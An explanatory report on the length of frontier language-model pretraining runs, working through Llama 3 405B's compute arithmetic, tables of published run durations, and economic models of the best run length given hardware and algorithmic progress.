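# How long frontier pretraining runs take and how far they could be shortened

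## What a pretraining run consists of and what fixes its length

A large language model computes with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In later stages, developers teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

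The work runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the first Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, took 12 hours to train on 8 GPUs in 2017. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, have since taken thousands of accelerators one to several months to train. The wall-clock duration of a run is the time from start to end, including stoppages. Adding accelerators shortens it up to a point that depends on how well the work divides among them.

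Meta's Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, is a convenient worked example because Meta published most of the relevant figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Developers have since trained larger models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

### One step

Pretraining proceeds in steps, each of which uses a batch of text to update the weights once. In the main part of the Llama 3 run, each batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens (Meta writes 16M).

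In the forward pass, the accelerators turn each token into a list of 16,384 numbers and pass it through the model's 126 layers in order. At each layer, they multiply the list by the layer's weights and use an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens in the sequence. After the last layer, they compute a probability for every token in a vocabulary of 128,000. The loss is a single number that measures how little probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

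The backward pass goes through the same layers from last to first. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

Meta split the work across 16,384 accelerators, arranged in 128 groups of 128. Each group held a complete copy of the model, spread over its chips, and processed 16 of the 2,048 sequences. At the end of the backward pass, each group had a different set of gradients, and the groups exchanged and combined them. The optimiser, a fixed rule, then used the combined gradients to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. All the copies made the same update, so they stayed identical and the next step could start.

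The time an exchange takes depends on bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can move per second, and latency is the minimum delay before a message arrives, however small the message. On Meta's network each GPU had a link of 50 gigabytes per second, and delays ran up to tens of microseconds. A gigabyte takes about 20 milliseconds to cross such a link, so latency is negligible. A kilobyte takes 20 nanoseconds, so latency accounts for nearly all of the time. The gradient exchange is large and happens once per step. Inside a group, the chips exchange partial results far more often. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, count four exchanges in every layer that the calculation must wait for.

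### Duration from the amount of arithmetic

Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of the same size in the backward pass, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For Meta's model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, that comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Meta rounds to 3.8 × 10²⁵. The count omits combining the gradients and updating the weights because they add so little arithmetic.

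*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) use the same training-time formula, with a factor of 8 instead of 6. The extra 2 accounts for a second forward pass, which chips perform to recalculate intermediate results they lack the memory to keep. Meta's engineers trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens without this second pass.

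An H100, the NVIDIA GPU that Meta used, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) in this run's 16-bit number format, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), a set of scripts and timings for the same model. No run gets near that peak, because chips spend part of each second fetching numbers from memory or waiting for data from other chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that goes into training the model. Meta reached about 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, an MFU of 41%.

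That is an ordinary figure for a run of this size. Deepak Narayanan, a researcher at NVIDIA, reports 405 TFLOP/s, also 41%, for the company's Nemotron-4 340B on 6,144 GPUs. Smaller clusters tend to do better. Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B reached 49% on 2,048 older A100 GPUs, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, and NVIDIA's timings of Llama 405B on 2,304 H100s imply 54%. But MFU is a percentage of a theoretical peak that depends on the number format. When NVIDIA switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the time per step fell from 17.7 to 11.2 seconds, but MFU also fell, from 54% to 43%, because the theoretical peak had doubled.

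There is one more loss. When a chip fails, the whole job may have to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and the chips then repeat whatever they had done since that copy. Effective training time is the share of wall-clock time in which the run makes progress that is kept. Meta reports more than 90%. These are all the inputs that the calculation needs:

| Llama 3 405B | Figure |
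|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion |
| Layers | 126 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| Total arithmetic | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Accelerators | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Peak rate per accelerator | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Achieved rate per accelerator | about 400 TFLOP/s |
| MFU | 41% |
| Largest batch size | 16.8 million tokens |
| Effective training time | above 90% |

The first formula for the length of a run is then

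duration = total FLOP ÷ (accelerators × peak rate × MFU × effective training time)

For Llama 3, 16,384 chips running at 400 TFLOP/s each perform 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run's 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5.78 million seconds, or 67 days, without interruption. At 90% effective training time, it would take 74 days.

Meta set the numerator, a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before the run began. It trained many small models, each using at most 10²² FLOP, to find how best to divide such a budget between parameters and text. The trend fitted to their results predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose values close to these. Another developer that copies the recipe keeps the same numbers and can change only the hardware.

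### Duration from the number of steps

The second formula counts steps:

duration = (tokens ÷ batch size) × seconds per step ÷ effective training time

Training on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16.8 million takes about 930,000 steps. Each step requires 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million = 4.08 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16,384 chips running at 400 TFLOP/s each finish in 6.2 seconds. Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step again gives 5.78 million seconds, or 67 days, which becomes 74 days with the stoppages.

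The two formulas agree by construction, because engineers calculate MFU from the measured time of a step. Meta's count of chip time provides a separate check. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's data on the whole model family, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, or about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. The formulas give 74 days, and the FLOP count may explain the difference. The factor of 6 leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which NVIDIA includes, making its total about 9% higher. If Meta's rate of 400 TFLOP/s also includes that work, the estimate rises to 81 days, and the recorded figure falls between the two estimates.

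The run also took more steps than the simple division gives, roughly 1.1 million. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens to keep the early phase stable, soon doubled them, and reached 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens. The extra steps barely affected Meta's training time, since a step with half the tokens takes about half as long on the same chips, but they would matter a good deal to somebody trying to finish in a week.

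### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Under the first formula, each doubling of accelerators halves the duration, as long as MFU and effective training time do not fall. This cannot continue indefinitely. The second formula does not include the number of accelerators, so added chips can shorten the run only by reducing the seconds per step. Once those stop falling, the run has reached its floor, the shortest wall-clock duration that more accelerators can achieve.

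Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that training steps and layers must both be computed in sequence. Each gradient depends on the weights that the previous step produced, so even a thousand clusters could not start step 500,001 before finishing step 500,000. Within a step, layer 50 needs the output of layer 49, and the backward pass needs the end of the forward pass. The work inside a layer and the text inside a batch can be divided and processed in parallel.

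The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If a share s of a job cannot be divided, then n processors speed up the job by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a fraction s of a job is serial, the speedup stays below 1/s however many processors are used. A job that is 5% serial can never run more than 20 times faster than on one processor.

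In Meta's runs with a fixed batch size of 16 million tokens, throughput fell from 430 TFLOP/s per GPU on 8,192 GPUs to 400 on 16,384. Doubling the GPUs therefore cut the time per step from about 11.6 seconds to 6.2, a speed-up of 1.86 instead of 2. Much of the loss came from idle time. Each group of 128 GPUs split the model's layers across 16 sets of GPUs in sequence, and the later sets were idle until the first sequences reached them. That wait lasts about as long for 16 sequences as for 32, so it takes up a larger share of the step when each group processes fewer sequences. Chu and colleagues found that idle time rose from 5% of computing time to 12% when each group's share of the batch halved.

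If we split the step into a fixed part and a part that shrinks with more chips, these two timings imply a fixed part of about 0.9 seconds, or 0.6 using Meta's rounded MFU percentages instead. Over a million steps, the fixed part adds up to seven to ten days, compared with the two months or more that the run needed. The estimate rests on two rounded measurements of one arrangement of chips. It could be too high or too low, because engineers with more chips would arrange them differently and some communication takes longer on larger clusters.

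Taking fewer serial steps, with a larger batch at each, might shorten a run. When NVIDIA went from 576 GPUs to 2,304 and raised the batch in proportion, the time per step rose only from 17.5 to 17.7 seconds, and the projected time to process a trillion tokens fell from 98 days to 25. But NVIDIA ran only 50 steps on synthetic data, which measures how fast the chips process tokens, not how much a model learns from them.

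The first limit on shortening a run by adding chips is batch size. Beyond the critical batch size, a larger batch no longer cuts the number of steps in proportion, and more and more of the extra data is wasted. The second is communication. Splitting the work into smaller pieces leaves each chip less to calculate between exchanges, until a step consists mostly of moving data and waiting out latency. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* calls this condition "communication bound". It prevents what the guide calls "strong scaling", which means running the same job on more chips to finish it sooner. The third is interruptions. A larger cluster has more parts that can fail, any one of them can stop the whole job, and adding chips does not recover the calendar time lost to each restart.

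## How long large pretraining runs have taken

Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, sometimes the number of chips, but only occasionally how many days training took. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an essay from a 2023 mentoring programme for Harvard students, started with a list of 746 training runs but used only 95, mostly because the rest had no recorded length. When Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what runs cost in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, they often knew the chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) but not the calendar time.

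The fullest list of training times comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable AI models of all kinds. It gives training times for about 185 models published between June 2010 and July 2025. Of these, 30 date from 2022, 28 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and 3 from the first seven months of 2025. Part of the drop may be due to a lag in Epoch's data entry. The drop also fits with leading developers starting to keep such details private. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the hardware or the amount of computing used to train it.

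Cottier and colleagues, who worked from the same database, took training times from each model's original publication where they could. Epoch does not mark which lengths in its list are developers' own figures and which are estimates. The lengths for OPT-175B and BLOOM are probably the developers' own, since they documented their runs in detail. Those for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large and Grok 3 are more likely to be outside estimates because the models are closed. Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google did not give the exact number of TPUs used to train Gemini Ultra.

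The American start-up Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, a model of about 400 billion parameters, in 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, according to The Decoder, which attributes the 33-day figure to the company. VentureBeat quotes Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, giving the same figure for pretraining.

The table's chips column has an entry only where a developer or another author gives a count, because Epoch's list has none. The average rate is the run's arithmetic divided by its length in days, including stoppages. A rate of 1 corresponds to about 2,500 H100s running as fast as Meta's did.

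| Model | Published | Chips | FLOP | Days | Average rate (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Who gives the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | May 2020 | – | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 0.24 | Epoch AI |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Oct 2021 | – | 8.6 × 10²³ | 32 | 0.31 | Epoch AI |
| Gopher 280B | Dec 2021 | – | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 | 0.19 | Epoch AI |
| PaLM 540B | Apr 2022 | – | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 0.45 | Epoch AI |
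| OPT-175B | May 2022 | – | 4.3 × 10²³ | 33 | 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| BLOOM-176B | Jul 2022 | – | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 | 0.04 | Epoch AI |
| LLaMA 65B | Feb 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 | 0.30 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.6 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 70B | Jul 2023 | – | 8.1 × 10²³ | 72 | 0.13 | Epoch AI |
| Falcon-180B | Sep 2023 | – | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 0.24 | Epoch AI |
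| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | TPUs, exact number unreported | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.8 | Epoch AI |
| MegaScale production run | Feb 2024 | – | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 21 | 2.1 | Epoch AI |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | – | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 1.2 | Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 6,144 H100 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 2.3 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 405B | Jul 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.9 | Epoch AI |
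| Llama 3 405B | Jul 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 78 | 5.6 | calculated from Meta's GPU-hours |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | – | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 45 | Epoch AI |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Jul 2025 | – | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 0.23 | Epoch AI |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | 33 | 0.47 | Arcee |

The amount of arithmetic in a training run is a poor guide to how long it took. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days, while a model that ByteDance trained on MegaScale, its system for very large clusters, took 21 days with almost the same number of FLOP. BLOOM needed a fifth more arithmetic than GPT-3 but took nearly eight times as long. In each pair, the average computing speed differed by about as much as the duration, so the slower developers had less hardware or less efficient hardware.

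The six largest runs, from Mistral Large to Grok 3, span a 32-fold range in total FLOP, yet all of them lasted between 89 and 104 days. Developers may well settle on about three months and buy or rent enough chips to finish in that time. But some of the agreement could come from how the figures were estimated. An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a closed model used has to assume a duration to estimate its total FLOP, and three months is the natural guess. If that happened, neither the FLOP nor the days in that model's row is independent evidence.

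The figures for the Nemotron-4 340B run are at least consistent with one another. At the 405 TFLOP/s per GPU that Narayanan reports for 6,144 GPUs, its 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 84 days without stoppages. Epoch's figure of 92 days would then imply an effective training time of about 91%, close to what Meta reports for Llama 3.

### Recent runs with partial figures

Arcee's run is small next to the largest in the table, but it is well documented. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion training tokens and 4 active "experts" per token out of 256. About 13 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count in the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Atkins told VentureBeat that the same run would probably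 have taken two to three months on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. VentureBeat puts the B300 at roughly twice Hopper's speed, which would lengthen the run from 33 days to about 66, at the low end of his range.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the "full training" of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants. That would be 57 days on 2,048 chips or 28 days on 4,096, so the length of the run can't be calculated without knowing the size of the cluster. "Full training" may also include stages after pretraining, in which case pretraining alone would have taken less time.

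The pretraining chapter of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers the successor, V4, gives token counts and batch sizes but not the number of chips or days. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. This took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of Llama 3's total, though V4-Pro has four times as many parameters. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With batches of up to 94.4 million tokens for Pro and 75.5 million for Flash, the runs took at least 350,000 and 424,000 steps, and somewhat more in practice because the batches started small. Llama 3 needed roughly 1.1 million steps. These counts don't give the runs' duration without the time per step, but they show that the number of serial steps in a large run can fall by half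 or more from one recipe to another.

### Llama 3 405B: 54, 78 or 89 days

Sources give four different lengths for Meta's run. One of them, "around 2 months", comes from Epoch AI's essay on data movement and is shorter than the figure in Epoch AI's dataset.

Pretraining Llama 3 405B took longer than 54 days. Meta's "54-day snapshot period of pre-training" was the window in which its engineers counted interruptions, but Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, misread it as "a 54-day Llama 3 405 billion parameter model training run". Meta's 16,384 GPUs would have needed 67 days even without a stoppage.

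The 78-day figure, calculated from Meta's GPU-hours, assumes that all 16,384 GPUs ran for the whole period. Meta says only that it used "up to" that many, and its breakdown of the run by stage includes a configuration with 8,192. Two days on 8,192 GPUs use the same GPU-hours as one day on 16,384, so every two days at the smaller size make the run one day longer. About 21 days on 8,192 GPUs and 68 on 16,384 would use Meta's total GPU-hours in 89 days.

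That is a guess at how the two figures could fit, since Epoch does not explain its figure of 89 days. Spread over 89 days, the run's computation averages 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, three quarters of the full cluster's rate. Meta reports an effective training time above 90%, so stoppages alone cannot account for the gap. If the 89-day figure is right, either the cluster was smaller for part of the run or the 89 days include time outside the main run.

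The GPU-hour figure may also include more than pretraining, since Microsoft's copy of Meta's data describes it as the total GPU time required for training each model. If Meta included the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions, 78 days is slightly too high. The same page also lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models combined. Dividing that total by 16,384 gives 100 days, which is not the length of any one run. The evidence supports a pretraining run of about 78 days for the 405B model, or up to 89 if Meta used fewer chips for part of it.

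### Trends in run length

Epoch AI finds that across notable models of all kinds since 2010, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model, the length of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year, doubling roughly every four years. For frontier language models, it estimates a faster growth factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5, or a doubling about every two years. The frontier sample is 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and that have an estimated training length. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the length against publication date, and got the interval by refitting the line to many random resamplings of the data.

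Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and the rest to more and faster chips. The table shows a similar pattern. From GPT-3 to Grok 3, training compute grew about 1,100-fold, run length sixfold and the average computing rate nearly 190-fold.

Most of that lengthening happened early, though. GPT-3 took 15 days and GPT-4, less than three years later, took 95. If run lengths had kept growing 1.4 times a year from there, they would have reached about 180 days by February 2025, when Grok 3 appeared, but Epoch lists Grok 3 at 90. The confidence interval reflects which models happened to be in the sample, not the uncertainty that comes from fitting one straight line to a steep stretch and a flat one. Half a dozen run lengths, several of them probably estimates, are too few to show that growth has levelled off, but they are reason enough to distrust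 the line as a forecast. Epoch projects that frontier runs will reach about nine months, its estimate of the longest worthwhile run, around 2027. Starting from Grok 3's 90 days, the same growth rate would get there in 2028.

The slower trend is also easy to miss in a smaller sample. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* reports no relationship between year and run length in its data, although the longest run of each year tended to get longer. It suggests that this increase may reflect sample size, since the data include many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years, and a larger sample tends to have a larger maximum. Growth of 1.2 times a year is also small compared with the variation within a single year. Epoch's entries for 2022 range from less than a day, for a weather model, to 120 days, for an Amazon language model with 20 billion parameters.

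### What a length in days leaves out

The cluster can change during a pretraining run, so a figure like "33 days on 2,048 GPUs" may not describe the whole run. Arcee trained two smaller siblings of Trinity Large on clusters that grew during training, one from 256 to 512 GPUs and the other from 64 to 512, and doubled the batch size when it added the chips. Multiplying the final cluster size by the total days would give far too many chip-hours for these runs. Epoch believes that developers of frontier models can also add new chips partway through, with some engineering effort. The Harvard essay cites members of the EleutherAI research community's Discord server for a claim that OpenAI changed hardware midway through GPT-4's run and that the change lengthened it, but this claim is second-hand.

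Arcee's engineers kept improving the set-up while Trinity Large was training. The B300 was new, and early versions of PyTorch, the software framework they used, did not fully support it, while later versions ran more slowly. They tried several versions before finding one that worked well, and a later upgrade made training about 5% faster. Firmware updates gradually reduced the GPU faults. Before the last phase, the engineers also rewrote how the run fed documents to the model. A second run with the same recipe would start with all these fixes in place and should take a little less than the 33 days this one took.

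A run's length also doesn't show how much work was repeated. When the loss jumped suddenly during V4's training, DeepSeek's engineers at first rolled the model back to an earlier checkpoint and carried on, but the jumps came back. They then built a system that detects a jump, rolls back a short way and switches to a more stable method of assigning tokens to experts, which takes about 20% more time, before returning to normal training. DeepSeek says the total overhead was negligible. It does not say how much text the model processed twice, and the token count of 33 trillion would be the same regardless of the amount.

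The length of a run also depends on when it is considered to start and end. DeepSeek lengthened V4's training sequences from about 4,000 tokens to a million during pretraining, so any length for V4 would include that work. Arcee treats the same kind of lengthening as a separate stage after the main run, and it is unclear from Atkins's remark whether his 33 days include it. Meta counts its long-sequence stage, about 800 billion tokens, as part of pretraining. The original Transformer has two reported lengths, 12 hours in Epoch's essay on data movement and 3.5 days in Epoch's dataset, because the 2017 paper reports results for two sizes of the model and each figure is for one of them.

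The largest gap is that we can infer very little from a run's duration about how short it could have been. Trinity Large needed roughly 140,000 steps, going by its batch sizes of 101 million and later 134 million tokens, so each step took about 20 seconds on average. Llama 3's steps took about 6 seconds at full batch size on eight times as many GPUs. Arcee may have been able to speed up its steps by adding chips, but it had 2,048 B300s, and we can't tell from the record how long the run would have taken on 20,000.

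The short runs in the table are more informative than the long ones, because a run's duration shows that its model could be trained in that time, not that it needed that long. Falcon-180B took 180 days, but ByteDance did the same amount of arithmetic in three weeks. Runs might get shorter still. At Grok 3's average rate of 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the highest in the table, the arithmetic of Llama 3 405B would take about ten days, or less than a second for each of its million or so steps. That estimate relies on Epoch's numbers for a closed model, and it assumes that the Grok 3 cluster could keep its chips as busy on Meta's recipe.

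## Why developers choose runs of a few months

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, chose how long to train SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, before it knew how many chips it would use. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) sets out the calculation. The company's engineers estimated that training would take 1.98 × 10²³ FLOP, expected 216 TFLOP/s from each H100 and aimed to finish in four weeks. That required 379 GPUs, and they secured 384. The run took 24 days, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, so the GPUs averaged about 250 TFLOP/s.

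With a two-week target, the same division would have given about 760 GPUs. The 24 days therefore mostly reflect Hugging Face's plan, and are very little evidence of how short the run could have been. Something similar may be true of much larger runs. In a personal blog post, alby13 (2026) relays a statement by Elon Musk that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months at the Colossus 2 data centre. According to the same post, seven models were training there at once. If that second-hand account is right, the largest model had only part of the site's chips, and Musk's engineers could have tried to finish it sooner by delaying the other six.

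### The best length for a fixed deadline

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why planning a run of several years would be a mistake. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed date by which the model must be ready, who buys all the chips on the day the run starts. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but chips bought later do more arithmetic per dollar.

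Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g per year. A run of T years has to start T years before the deadline, when a dollar buys only exp(−gT) times what it will buy on the deadline itself. The chips then work for T years, so the total is

compute ∝ T × exp(−gT)

The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − gT) × exp(−gT), which is positive when T is below 1/g and negative when T is above it, so the total peaks at T = 1/g. Starting a day earlier adds proportionally more working time to a short run than to a long one. Once the run is longer than 1/g, that gain is smaller than the loss from buying older chips.

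Better algorithms enter the formula in the same way. If a new recipe reaches the same result with a third of the arithmetic, each FLOP does the work of three under the old one, and a developer who starts early is stuck with the old recipe. "Effective compute" is the number of FLOP adjusted for this improvement. With this adjustment, g becomes the growth rate for hardware plus the growth rate for algorithms.

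The best length depends heavily on which kinds of progress g includes. By Sevilla and colleagues' figure, hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. With that progress alone, g is 0.281 and the best length is 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress cuts it to 1.2 years. If budgets also grow, at the nearly threefold yearly rate they estimated, a developer that waits also has more to spend, and the best length falls to 6.5 months. An arithmetic error originally made that figure 2.5 months. They corrected their table in 2023, but the essay's conclusion still has the old number.

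Epoch AI, where Sevilla is chief executive, updated the inputs in 2025. The 2022 rate of algorithmic progress came from computer vision, and the new estimate was much faster, a factor of 3 a year. Hardware price-performance improved by a factor of 1.35 a year. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of that width comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch's range for algorithmic progress is a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which alone moves the estimate from 12.1 months to 5.7. The range for hardware progress, a factor of 1.25 to 1.47 a year, moves it only from 9.1 months to 8.1.

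If frontier runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a one-year limit instead and estimates March 2029. Both dates depend on runs continuing to lengthen steadily, which run lengths since GPT-4 give some reason to doubt.

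The peak at 8.6 months is also quite flat. The table applies the formula with g = 1.40 to runs of different lengths.

| Run length | Effective compute, as a share of the best possible | Budget needed to match the best length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10% | 10 times |
| 1 month | 28% | 3.5 times |
| 3 months | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 94% | 1.06 times |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 1 |
| 12 months | 94% | 1.07 times |
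| 18 months | 70% | 1.4 times |

A developer that trains for six months instead of nearly nine loses only 6% of the effective compute, so even a small benefit from finishing early would justify the shorter run. At three months, the usual length of a frontier run, it loses a third. Either developers put a high value on finishing early or the formula overstates how much effective compute a short run loses.

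### Objections to the model

The formula probably overstates the cost, because it charges the full purchase price of the chips to a single run, as though they had no value afterward. According to the Harvard essay, which examined 95 past runs, companies keep using their GPUs, or rent them out, after a run finishes. Buying chips shortly before the deadline therefore costs much less than the formula implies.

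A developer that could rent any number of GPUs for any length of time would do best to wait until the last moment and spend its whole budget on a huge number of the newest chips. Sevilla and colleagues accept this, and say that their model does not apply to a renter that needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. For such a renter, the best run length is close to the shortest feasible one, which the economic argument doesn't help us find.

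The Harvard essay also rejects the assumption that hardware improves smoothly. New chips come out every year or two, and most runs are much shorter than that. A developer that delays a three-month run by three weeks will usually buy the same chip and gain nothing by waiting. Sevilla and colleagues had considered this and expected it to shift the best length by a few months at most. A shift of that size matters much more if the limit is 8.6 months rather than several years.

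The essay also compared the model with past runs. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded only the shortest of the model's limits, then 5.4 months. But the runs gave little evidence that developers followed the reasoning behind those limits. The average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the arithmetic per dollar. If developers were trading run length against better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-efficient hardware. The essay found no such relationship except in 2016, which had only four runs.

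Longer runs also got far more arithmetic per dollar, even among runs of more than 100 hours, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that most developers could have gained by training for longer. Arithmetic per dollar is the chips' speed per dollar multiplied by the length of the run, so some correlation with length is almost guaranteed, as the author acknowledges. The essay's test of larger runs also included everything above 10²⁰ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,000 times as much, so the result may have little bearing on frontier developers.

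More recent data on the frontier supports the point about old chips. Epoch AI finds that chip designs have a median "frontier lifespan" of 2.7 years. Developers may have stopped buying the old designs before the end of that period and kept using chips they already had. But a developer that already owns its chips has no purchase to delay, so hardware progress gives it little reason to wait.

The author was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but still considered its upper limits plausible. A cruder estimate, based on the longest past runs, gave an upper limit of about six months for any run before 2030. Epoch has since moved some way towards the author's view. In a reply to the essay, an Epoch staff member wrote that developers seem mostly to weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they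 lose by releasing late. The staff member still expected an upper limit of about a year to hold.

### Adding chips during a run

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla and colleagues began by assuming that a developer keeps the same chips throughout a run. Commenters on a forum copy of the paper objected that developers save checkpoints anyway, and could resume from one on newer hardware or with better methods. One reply explained that switching has drawbacks. New generations of GPUs differ in memory, number formats and connection speeds, so a model sized and shaped for the old chips will not make full use of the new ones. Changing methods halfway through may also harm the model in ways that show up only later. The reply cited OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, which engineers had modified throughout its training. When they trained it again from scratch, it needed only 20% as much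 training.

Epoch now believes that developers can add newly bought chips to a cluster partway through a run, which is less drastic than replacing the cluster. Its 2025 calculation therefore leaves out growing budgets, because money that arrives during a run can buy chips for that same run and developers don't need to wait for it. Epoch kept hardware progress in the formula because a developer that buys chips at any point gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

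Leaving out budget growth altogether is probably a mistake. In May 2026, Epoch added a case to the 2022 essay in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run but fixes the recipe at the start. Chips that arrive late run an outdated recipe, and if budgets grow quickly, those chips do much of the computation. With the 2022 growth rates, the best length is 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years when the budget is fixed. Solving the same equation with Epoch's 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

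### Chips, power and release dates

Doing a fixed amount of arithmetic in less time takes more hardware at once. Repeating Llama 3's arithmetic in a week instead of 67 uninterrupted days would take about 157,000 H100s, nearly ten times as many as Meta used, even if every chip ran as efficiently as Meta's did. The GPU-hours would be the same, and so would the bill if a developer could rent that many chips by the hour. But the developer would also need a network to join the chips and enough power to run them all at once. At an H100's rated maximum of 700 watts, the GPUs alone would draw about 110 megawatts, compared with 11.5 for Meta's cluster.

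Few companies could free that many chips, because the same hardware also serves customers and runs experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, the later training stages and serving the finished model. The article adds that even if companies had given up the other uses, they would still have lacked enough computing power in one place for a very large run. The industry as a whole can't easily solve this by buying more chips either. Epoch estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grows about 2.4 times a year, roughly as fast as the world's stock of NVIDIA chips. Frontier runs can grow faster than that stock only by taking a larger share of it.

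Finishing late, however, can reduce what a model earns. Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If he is right, each week of delay cuts into the period when the model earns the most.

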